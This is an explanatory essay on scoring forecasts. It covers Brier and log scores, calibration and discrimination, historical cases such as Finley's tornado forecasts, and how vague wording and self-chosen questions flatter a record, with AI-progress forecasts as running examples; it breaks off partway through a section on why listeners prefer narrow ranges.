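# Why vague status-quo predictions outscore bold technology forecasts

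## What makes a forecast vague, cautious or bold

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what later happened, to judge the forecasts and the people who made them. Much of it comes from meteorology, where people have argued about the right method for as long as they have made routine weather forecasts, according to *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a paper in the archive of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. People now use the same tools to judge forecasts of elections, economies and technologies.

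In technology, people who expect little to change, or who word their predictions loosely, often seem to end up with better records than people who predict specific breakthroughs. This can happen even when the breakthrough comes. A break (some writers say "discontinuity") is a change much larger or earlier than the current level or past trend would suggest. People often confuse how specific a forecast is with how far it departs from what others expect. Unless the two are separated, it is hard to discuss whether forecasters of breaks really do worse, and whether they deserve to.

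### Specific or vague, cautious or bold

A forecast is vague when many different outcomes would satisfy it. Its wording may be loose ("AI will transform medicine") or its range wide ("between 10 and 1,000 hours"). In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off in which a coarse estimate is more likely to be accurate than a fine one but is less informative.

A bold forecast gives an outcome much more probability than most informed people do, or much more than the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. A cautious forecast stays close to one or the other. A forecast can therefore lean towards boldness without being confident. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked back after seven weeks on a set of forecasts for the year. One gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all of AI research by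 the end of 2026, and several other forecasters, some of them usually more bullish, told Cotra that 10% seemed a bit high.

A forecast can be bold when someone makes it and still turn out far too low. The writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

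Todd also gives an example of each of the four combinations. His bold and specific example comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress whose claims include numbers and dates.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | AI will first solve an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054 (median answer of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | The largest AI company will have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) |
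| **Vague** | Most of the economy will go on "pretty much as normal for a while" (Todd, March 2025) | The next leap after 2026 "might take us into beyond-human-level problem solving" (Todd, March 2025) |

Both vague forecasts have held up so far. Todd counts the one about the economy as correct and thinks the one about problem solving is arguably already true of mathematics. The specific forecasts fared worse. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast, although formal validation could take several years. Anthropic's revenue that month was running at about $65 billion a year. If the mathematical result stands, the largest miss in the table is a cautious forecast, so caution doesn't make a forecast safe. The four examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often vague forecasts do better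 than specific ones.

Readers can also measure how wrong a specific forecast was, which they can't do for a forecast of "a while", but a count of hits and misses hides this advantage. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario they had helped write with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *AI 2027* therefore predicted progress that was too fast overall and revenue that was too low, and readers can calculate the size of each error.

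### Two meanings of "status quo"

The cautious-sounding advice to "bet on the status quo" is ambiguous. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* lists the usual standards against which meteorologists judge a forecast, including climatology (the long-run frequency of each kind of weather, a base rate) and persistence (the assumption that today's weather will continue). These two can give different forecasts. On a rainy day in a dry town, persistence implies rain tomorrow, while climatology implies sun.

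In technology, a "status quo" forecast can mean two different things, because many of the quantities being forecast are growing. It can mean that the level will stay the same (a no-change forecast) or that the recent rate of change will continue (a trend forecast). A trend forecast can imply a very large change in the level.

The time horizon, a measure of AI progress, shows how far apart these forecasts can be. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to carry out software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and reads off the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs.

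When Cotra made the January 2026 forecasts, the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours, so the no-change forecast for the end of the year was also five hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend forecast was somewhat under 20 hours. The two forecasts therefore give different answers to whether the horizon will pass 10 hours by December: no if the level stays the same, yes if the trend continues. In February, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

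The trend forecast is also ambiguous, because someone has to choose where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, but only 89 days from 2024 onwards. Over twelve months, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about 17, so a five-hour horizon would grow to 18 hours or 86. Cotra knew that the recent pace might be faster and settled on a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. By March, Cotra thought the true figure for December would exceed 100. Todd describes a similar compromise, in which forecasts often fell halfway between the older and newer trends while progress followed the newer one. These forecasters all expected large changes, and their errors came mostly from leaning towards the slower trend. Labelling their forecasts "bold" and no-change forecasts "status quo" would hide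 this source of error.

### When a question settles

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 100% to an outcome. It can be scored only after the question settles, meaning that it receives a final answer, which may be yes, no or a number. Vague questions may never settle, and even a precise one can be hard to settle if the measurement it depends on becomes unreliable. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which made a forecast of 24 hours hard to score. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

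Questions also settle at different times, so a forecasting record is usually incomplete. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks what it describes as the loudest public predictions about AI, listed 12 forecasts in mid-August 2026. Five had settled, with one hit (a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025) and four misses, which the site reports as a 20% success rate. The other seven were still open, so the final share could end up anywhere from one in 12 to eight in 12.

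### The Brier score and the log score

Hits and misses are a crude way to grade probabilities. The two most common alternatives are old: the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the Brier score to a paper by Brier in 1950 and the log score to one by Good in 1952. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

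Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gave 70% to something that happened gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on that question. Lower is better. The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = log₂(probability given to what happened)

The same forecast earns log₂(0.7) ≈ −0.51 bits, and here higher is better, with zero as the maximum.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probabilities they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *x*. The expected score is

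*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot change the term *q*(1 − *q*), and the term (*x* − *q*)² is zero only when the stated probability *x* equals the believed probability *q*. Someone who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating worsens the expected score.

The percentage of correct calls, by contrast, counts a forecast as correct if the probability was above one half and the event happened, or below one half and it didn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a 70% chance of a correct call whether they state 51% or 99%, so they neither gain nor lose by stating 70%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call such a rule proper but not strictly proper. People who praise a rule as "proper" usually mean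 strictly proper, which the percentage of correct calls is not.

The failure matters a good deal for breaks. Suppose most experts give a breakthrough 2%, one forecaster gives it 40%, and it happens. Under the percentage of correct calls everybody was wrong, and equally so. Under the Brier score the experts get 0.96 and the lone forecaster 0.36; under the log score they get −5.6 bits and −1.3. (If the breakthrough does not happen, the experts lead, and how often breaks come decides who is ahead in the long run.)

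Some scoring rules are improper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by stating a probability they don't believe. Averaging the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it, for example, rewards forecasters for calling likely events certain and unlikely ones impossible. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Someone who gives a break from the status quo a 10% chance expects a lower penalty for calling it impossible.

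Even strictly proper rules can rank the same forecasts differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of solar-flare forecasts. Those from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinitely bad log score, which can only happen when a forecaster calls something impossible and it then occurs. They explain that every proper rule is a weighted mixture of simple decisions about whether to act, each with its own probability threshold. A person for whom missing a break is nine times as bad as a false alarm (a predicted break that does not come) should act once the probability passes 10%. The percentage of correct calls depends only on the 50% threshold, whereas the Brier score weights all thresholds equally and the log score puts most weight near 0 and 100%. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote,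 found it unacceptable that the log score treats a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin".

### Calibration and discrimination

A single score mixes two abilities. Calibration is the ability to give probabilities that match how often events happen. For example, events given a 20% probability should happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

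Suppose 20 out of 100 events happen. Anna gives each event a 20% chance, the base rate. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't discriminate at all between the events that happen and those that don't. Ben gives 60% to each of the 20 events that happen and 50% to each of the other 80. He discriminates perfectly, since a reader who noticed the pattern could predict every outcome, but he is very poorly calibrated. Anna's Brier score is 0.16, which is better than Ben's 0.232.

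Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score in a way that shows where the difference comes from:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a constant base-rate forecast, 0.16 here for both. Anna has zero on the other two terms, discrimination and miscalibration. Ben's discrimination improves his score by the full 0.16, but his miscalibration worsens it by 0.232. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes that a forecasting system can separate one type of outcome from another even if its forecasts are wrong. Ben is an extreme case, but he shows that a forecaster can score worse while knowing much more about the future.

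Anna's forecasts can score higher without being more useful. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes how well a forecast matches its author's beliefs, how well it matches events, and how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. Anna may do well on the first two and still give an investor or a minister no reason to treat any one of the 100 questions differently from the rest.

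When a bold forecaster scores worse than a cautious one, the cause may be the forecaster, the scoring rule, the date of the count or the choice of questions. The forecaster may have claimed too much, stating 80% on evidence that supported 20%. The rule may give 2% and 40% the same score, or the count may have taken place while the slower questions were still open. The selection of cases can even reverse a ranking. In a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), a forecast with a deliberate upward bias did far worse than the best possible forecast over all cases, but better than it on the highest 5% of outcomes.

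## Why predicting no change scores well when breaks are rare

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884. Sergeant John Park Finley had been running a US Army tornado study for two years, as Beh (2024) recounts in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*. From March to May, Finley issued forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, marking each as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. He counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none, and reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct.

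Two months after Finley published, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could do better by forecasting "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map. The counts below come from the corrected version of Finley's table in Murphy (1996), *The Finley Affair*. The last column shows how Gilbert's constant forecast would have scored.

| Period | Forecasts | Tornado calls (correct) | Tornadoes | Finley correct | "No tornado" correct |
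|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 771 | 43 (6) | 13 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 934 | 25 (11) | 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 558 | 10 (8) | 14 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 540 | 22 (3) | 10 | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| All | 2,803 | 100 (28) | 51 | 96.6% | 98.2% |

Gilbert was right overall but overstated his case. In the reply, which Halbert (2021) quotes in *Library Series*, he claimed that the constant forecast had the higher percentage correct in every one of Finley's periods. It did not in the 8-hour forecasts for May, when eight of Finley's ten tornado calls were right. A "yes" raises the percentage correct only if it is more likely than not to be right. Over the whole three months, only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado calls were right, so making them gained him 28 correct forecasts and lost him 72. That net loss of 44 accounts for the entire gap between his 96.6%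 and the constant forecast's 98.2%.

Yet Finley knew something about tornadoes. One followed 28% of his tornado calls and only 0.9% of his other forecasts, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The constant forecast contains no such information. Some of his critics recognized this. Gilbert thought the work showed encouraging progress, and the mathematician Myrick Doolittle blamed the percentage score, writing in 1888 that Finley had given a striking illustration of the "worthlessness of such computations". In 1890 another writer, Nichols, observed that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary forecast. At 28%, Finley's "favourable" may have been a good warning, even though it was a bad forecast when he scored it as a plain "yes".

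### The rock that always predicts nothing

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in a series of parables, which another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes and answers one by one in *Rock is Strong*. In the first, a security guard who hears noises at night always assumes they are the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, and his employer could replace him with a rock bearing the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS". Another parable is about a futurist whom a rock could also replace. He dismisses every announcement of a revolutionary technology and ends up with the best Brier score of anyone.

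Alexander worries mainly about institutions. In another parable, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Honest volcanologists sometimes report that the lava looks odd, while their rivals secretly consult a rock that reads "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes false alarms and promotes advisers who were confident and correct. After some centuries all her advisers follow the rock, and then the volcano erupts. At those odds, an adviser who works for 40 years has a 96% chance of retiring before any eruption, so few would ever be proved wrong. Alexander adds that the experts' agreement misleads everybody else. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree, even though the experts used the same rule of thumb and added no evidence.

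Mowshowitz puts most of the blame on incentives. The queen, he says, wanted reassurance and paid for it, and the rock's full text is "TELL THE QUEEN THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". He suggests that she let others judge whether a warning was justified, reward it if it was, and become suspicious if too many years pass without one. He also argues that ignoring warnings can be the right policy. If a hurricane follows only 2% of hurricane warnings, a port that cancels every voyage when warned may lose more than it saves. He accepts that the calculation is very different if the event could kill everyone.

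He also doubts that the futurist would win, partly because "nothing ever changes" doesn't settle what to forecast. Mowshowitz asks what probability the rock implies for no country of at least five million people becoming a dictatorship within ten years. Countries do sometimes become dictatorships, so "nothing ever changes" could mean that every country keeps its current form of government or that countries become dictatorships at the usual rate.

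Mowshowitz also objects that the first real change would make the futurist's Brier score "explode" and make him lose all his points. This is true of the log score but not of the Brier score, where the penalty on a single question can't exceed 1. If one event in 1,000 happens, always predicting 0% gives an average Brier score of 0.001, while always predicting 0.1% gives 0.000999. Alexander's futurist is therefore not quite the best under the Brier score, but the difference is negligible.

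The figure of 99.9% also depends on how often someone asks the question. A former lifeguard who commented on Mowshowitz's post had to check the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and estimated that someone was drowning during about one in 100,000 checks. "Nobody is drowning" was right about 99.999% of the time. But the lifeguards at those pools made a few rescues each summer, so the same forecast made once for a whole summer would have been wrong. Finley similarly divided three months of weather into 8-hour periods across 18 districts, which produced 2,803 questions, nearly all with the answer "no". Someone who asks every month whether AI has transformed the economy can also be right most of the time by answering "no".

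In April 2026 the artist and software engineer Sterling Crispin built a working version of the rock, a program that only ever buys "No" on the prediction market Polymarket. About 73.3% of the site's questions end in "No", according to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*, but the bot has lost money. A "No" contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, and its price already reflects how unlikely traders think the event is. At 75 cents each, contracts that pay out 73.3% of the time lose the buyer about 2 cents apiece on average. Crispin set the bot to pay no more than 65 cents, but "No" is that cheap only when traders see a real chance of "Yes", so the 73.3% for the whole site may not apply to those questions. A trader can expect to profit only by using information the price doesn't already reflect, which a bot that always buys "No" doesn't do.

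### Four forecasters and 100 possible breaks

To see what each scoring rule can detect, suppose four forecasters consider the same 100 possible breaks, of which 5 happen. The first is the rock, which gives every break 0%. The second knows only the base rate and gives every break 5%. The third is bold and informed, and gives 50% to 8 breaks, of which 4 happen, and 1% to the other 92, of which 1 happens. The fourth is bold and reckless, and gives 50% to 20 breaks, of which 2 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 3 happen. A forecast of 50% or more counts as a "yes".

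| Forecaster | Correct calls | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score, bits per question (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 95% | 0.0500 | −∞ |
| Base-rate | 95% | 0.0475 | −0.286 |
| Informed | 95% | 0.0299 | −0.160 |
| Reckless | 79% | 0.0790 | −0.387 |

The reckless forecaster, who says "yes" 20 times and is right twice, gets a lower percentage of correct calls than the rock, which always says "no". But the informed forecaster and the rock both score 95%, because the informed forecaster's eight "yes" calls gain four correct answers and lose four. Stating 40% on those eight questions would also leave the percentage at 95%, because every forecast would then count as a "no".

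The informed forecaster gets a lower, and so better, Brier score than the rock. The forecaster scores 0.25 on each of the eight 50% forecasts, or 2.00 in all, 0.98 on the one break given 1%, and about 0.01 on the remaining 91 questions together. That totals 2.99, or 0.0299 per question. The rock scores 0 on 95 questions and 1 on each of the other five.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters were tempted to play the scoring system instead of forecasting the weather. He wanted a rule under which someone with no skill would do best by stating the long-run frequencies, and would gain nothing by naming the most common outcome every time. In his example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. On today's scale, where scores are half of his and lower is better, forecasting a 30% chance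 of rain every time scores 0.21, while forecasting 0% every time would score 0.30.

This protection is very weak when events are rare. A constant forecast scores worse than the base rate by the square of the gap between them, so the rock, which always forecasts 0%, does worse by the base rate squared. That is 0.09 in Brier's rain example, 0.0025 in the example with 100 breaks, and one millionth when the base rate is one in 1,000. The rock also beats any constant forecast of more than twice the base rate. If 5% of breaks happen, someone who says 11% every time does worse than the rock.

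### Where the informed forecaster gains

Splitting each Brier score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty shows what each forecaster got right. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the exact terms. The first step is to group the questions by the probability that the forecaster stated. Let *N* be the number of questions, *n* the number in a group, *P* the probability stated for that group, *f* the share of its events that happened, and *b* the base rate over all the questions. Then

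miscalibration = sum over groups of (*n*/*N*)(*P* − *f*)²

discrimination = sum over groups of (*n*/*N*)(*f* − *b*)²

uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Informed | less than 0.0001 | 0.0176 | 0.0475 | 0.0299 |
| Reckless | 0.0321 | 0.0006 | 0.0475 | 0.0790 |

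The informed forecaster's advantage comes entirely from discrimination, mostly on eight questions. Breaks happened on half of them, which is 45 percentage points above the base rate, so they contribute 0.08 × 0.45² = 0.0162. The other 92 questions add only 0.0014. The rock has no discrimination, but its miscalibration is tiny because its forecast of 0% is close to the 5% base rate.

The reckless forecaster did know a little, since breaks happened on 10% of the 20 questions this forecaster picked out and on 3.75% of the rest. Stating 50% where 10% was right worsened the score by 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.032. Someone who replaced each 50% with 10%, and each 5% with 3.75%, would score 0.0469, slightly better than the base-rate forecaster. Zhu and Ebert, two weather-forecasting researchers, point out that people can correct calibration afterwards by statistical means but can't add discrimination that way.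 A reader with a long enough record can therefore learn to discount an overconfident forecaster, but can't learn from the rock which questions are more likely to see a break.

Finley's forecasts show the same thing with real data. Scored as certainties, they have a Brier score of 0.034, almost twice the 0.018 of "no tornado" every time. If he had stated 28% when conditions were favourable and 0.9% when they weren't, his score would have been 0.015, better than the constant forecast. (Those two percentages come from the same three months, so this flatters him somewhat.)

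The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, which makes raw Brier scores misleading. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that always stating the base rate earns 0.25 if half the events happen but only 0.09 if 10% or 90% of them do. The rock's 0.05 would be excellent on close elections, but on rare breaks it is worse than the score from always stating the base rate. Comparing forecasters' Brier scores is fair only if they answered the same questions, or at least questions with similar base rates.

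The base rate may also be too easy a standard. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best simple alternative, which should use any trend or persistence in the data. He tested forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of clear warming. Discrimination was 0.079 degrees on his scoring scale when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043, a little over half as much, against a simple model based on the previous summer. Similarly, much of the apparent skill in forecasting a technology that improves every year may come from extending the trend.

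### What the log score does to a flat 0%

Under the log score the rock comes last, because it gave a 0% chance to five events that happened, and no number of correct answers can make up for that. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this is right. He imagines an event with a true chance of 10% and two forecasters, one who always says 0% and one who always says 25%. The Brier score favours the 0% forecast (0.1000 against 0.1125). Jewson calls that forecast a disaster, since it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and he concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

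Whether Jewson is right depends on how people use the forecasts. If the true probability is 10%, someone who should act at anything above 5% would be wrong to trust the 0% forecast, as would someone who should act only above 20% to trust the 25% one. The Brier score weights all such thresholds equally, so it penalizes being 15 points too high more than being 10 points too low. Jewson's case is strong for breaks that matter a great deal, like Finley's tornadoes, because people should act on those even at low probabilities.

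A forecaster can avoid the log score's infinite penalty by never stating exactly zero. In the example with 100 breaks, a constant forecast of 1% would score −0.346 bits per question, better than the reckless forecaster's −0.387 but worse than the base-rate forecaster's −0.286. A constant forecast of 0.1% would score −0.500, worse than both. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0%, 0.1% and 1% are almost equivalent, with scores between 0.049 and 0.050. The log score therefore penalizes overconfidence that nothing will change, even when the forecast is above zero.

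### How many questions it takes

Both the Brier score and the log score rank the informed forecaster first and the base-rate forecaster ahead of the reckless one, so a strictly proper rule can separate knowledge from recklessness where the percentage of correct calls can't. But this takes many questions, because so few of them contain a break. Suppose the informed forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, so each break given 50% has an even chance. The rock would still get the better Brier score by luck 25% of the time over 25 questions, about 8% over 100 and about 0.1% over 400. In the 25-question case, only two questions are at 50%, and the rock scores better whenever neither break happens. These figures assume independent questions. When breaks have a common cause, as they often do in a field like AI, 100 questions provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would.

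Luck has an even larger effect on scores considered individually. Hoessly simulated a medical model that predicted every patient's true risk, so no model could have done better. Its median Brier score was 0.054, but with 300 patients the middle 95% of scores ranged from 0.037 to 0.074. Forecasters who answer the same questions share some of this luck, which is another reason to compare them directly.

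Splitting a score into its parts needs even more caution. With few questions in each group, the observed frequencies partly reflect chance, and the calculation counts some of that chance as discrimination. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the result overstates how well the forecaster could do after recalibration. In the extreme case, a forecaster states a different probability for every question, so each question forms its own group with an observed frequency of 0 or 100%, and the formula gives perfect discrimination even if the probabilities were random. The AI Forecast Ledger's five settled forecasts are far too few for any of these methods.

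## How imprecise wording and self-chosen questions raise a score

A proper scoring rule requires a stated probability and an agreed outcome, and comparing two forecasters fairly also requires that they answer the same questions. Public predictions about technology often lack at least one of these. Forecasters can then improve their records without better foresight by leaving out details, writing "could" instead of a number, deciding afterwards what their words meant, or sticking to easy questions.

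### Leaving out details

Adding detail to a claim never makes it more probable, because whenever the detailed claim is true, the simpler one is too. Suppose that in 2021 a well-informed person gave the following probabilities to four claims, three of them about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The probabilities are invented. A claim with probability *p* contains log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so people learn more from hearing that an unlikely claim is true.

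| Claim | Probability | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves at mathematics | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| AI wins Olympiad gold some day | 80% | 0.32 bits |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2030 | 40% | 1.32 bits |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 10% | 3.32 bits |

Adding the 2030 deadline halves the probability, which adds one bit. Moving the deadline to 2025 divides it by four, which adds two more.

AI reached a gold-medal score in 2025, so all four claims came true. Counting hits gives each the same credit, although the last contains over 200 times as much information as the first. Two people who agreed completely about AI could expect to be right 99% of the time if they made only claims like the first, but 10% of the time if they made only claims like the last.

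Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes and states a probability *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.01 for the first claim, 0.16 for the second, 0.24 for the third and 0.09 for the fourth. The fourth claim is the most specific, but it has a better expected score than the second and third because the forecaster is fairly sure it's false. The Brier score therefore favours questions with a nearly certain answer, whether the wording is vague or specific. Specific claims hurt a forecaster's record most when the forecaster can only assert them or stay silent.

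### Words instead of numbers

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that had worked on the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

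No attack came, so the estimate's Brier score would be a good 0.04 if "serious possibility" meant 20%, and a bad 0.64 if it meant 80%. Nobody can say which score is right, because the people who agreed on the wording had different probabilities in mind.

Other common phrases also cover wide ranges of probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, lists some of them in *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?* (2016). "It could happen" can mean anything from 2% to 56%, and "a real possibility" anything from 22% to 89%. Only phrases close to certainty, such as "slam dunk" (95% to 100%), have a narrow range.

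Kent proposed a chart that tied five phrases to numbers, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). The five did not include "could", which he treated as a synonym for "possible". He wanted to reserve "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and to which analysts couldn't assign any odds. If someone uses "could" in this sense to write that AI could match the best mathematicians by 2030, no outcome can contradict the claim.

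The chart worked less well for unlikely but important events. Kent noticed that if analysts gave something a 30% chance and wrote "improbable", as the chart required, readers would take the warning less seriously than the analysts intended.

Kent's proposal was not adopted at the time, which Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* attributes to inertia and bad incentives. People who give numbers risk unfair criticism. For example, the article describes how the journalist David Leonhardt called a forecast "wrong" after a court upheld a law, although the forecast had given that outcome a 25% chance.

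Vague wording can keep a large part of a forecasting record from being scored. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and found 1,609, or 44%, too imprecise to convert into numbers. The other 2,013 were well calibrated and discriminated well between events that happened and events that didn't. Even with every unusable forecast counted as 50%, the overall record was still much better than guesswork. That reflects well on the analysts, but it assumes that their vague forecasts were no worse than coin tosses.

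### Changing the meaning afterwards

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess the plan. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good. The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said they had expected people to read "a fair chance" as "not too good".

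The private figure of 30% supports Gray's account. Without it, nobody could tell whether his explanation was just an excuse, and if the invasion had succeeded, "a fair chance" would have passed for a correct forecast. The phrase can naturally be read either way. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants what "a fair chance" meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

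A forecaster who can decide afterwards what a vague word meant can outscore one who knows the true odds. Suppose a forecaster always writes "could", then claims to have meant 56% if the event happens and 2% if it doesn't. The Brier score, where lower is better, is then 0.19 for events that happen and 0.0004 for those that don't. If the true probability is 30%, this forecaster averages 0.06, while someone who honestly states 30% averages 0.21. The vague forecaster scores better than one who states the true probability whenever that probability is between about 0.05% and 80%.

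Readers may even reinterpret a forecast themselves. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told Norwegian students that experts expected a lake to rise by 20–60 cm. The students filled in the numbers they thought experts would give for how much the lake "will most likely" rise and how much it "can" rise, usually choosing 40 and 60 cm. Some then learned that the lake had risen by 70 cm. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right), they rated the "can" forecast 5.7 and the "most likely" forecast 4.2. In a similar experiment, a plain forecast of 20–60 cm also got 4.2 when the lake rose by 70 cm. The word "can" seems to have made the upper limit seem less strict.

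A forecast can be vague about the event as well as the probability. Supporters of Todd's forecast of "beyond-human-level problem solving" can cite mathematics as evidence that it came true, while critics can cite other kinds of problem as evidence that it didn't. "AI will transform medicine" is even vaguer, since a supporter can count faster reading of scans as a transformation, while a critic can wait until people live longer.

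According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), predictions about policy often rest on elaborate theories of human nature, and apparent failures rarely shake confidence in those theories.

### Choosing the questions

Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their raw Brier scores by choosing easy ones. The percentage of correct calls has the same weakness. Someone who knows the exact odds can expect 19 correct calls out of 20 on questions where the more likely answer has a 95% chance, but only 12 out of 20 where it has a 60% chance.

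Easy claims can also hide how unlikely a bold one is. A forecaster who makes one claim with a 30% chance of coming true and nine with a 98% chance can expect to be right about 91% of the time. A reader who sees that figure may trust the bold claim far too much.

People may choose easy questions without trying to raise their scores, because they write about what they feel sure of. In many public records, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard, forecasters choose and grade their own predictions.

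Self-selection also makes precision hard to interpret. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people who gave narrower ranges captured the truth less often, but that ranges contained the truth more often on questions that drew narrower ranges on average. When forecasters answer different questions, one who gives precise forecasts and has a good record may be skilful or may just have picked better-understood quantities.

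Easy questions don't explain every good forecasting record. Intelligence analysts have less freedom than pundits to choose their questions, since their customers can insist on an answer. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* tested whether the analysts did well because their topics were easy, and found no support for this. The analysts forecast just as well in the key judgments of their reports as elsewhere.

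### Why listeners prefer narrow ranges

People give details even though vagueness helps their record, partly because listeners want them. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes an early experiment in which participants imagined being a senator who gets estimates from two aides and later learns the truth. In one case, the aides estimated federal spending on education at $20–40 billion and $18–20 billion, and the answer was $22.5 billion. Participants said which aide they would rather consult in future. Their choices fitted a model in which people trade accuracy against informativeness.

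Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe a more extreme case from their 1995 study. Participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and learned that the true number was 159. 90% preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the true number.

In their model, the size of an error depends on how precise the speaker claimed to be:

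normalized error = (truth − midpoint) / width

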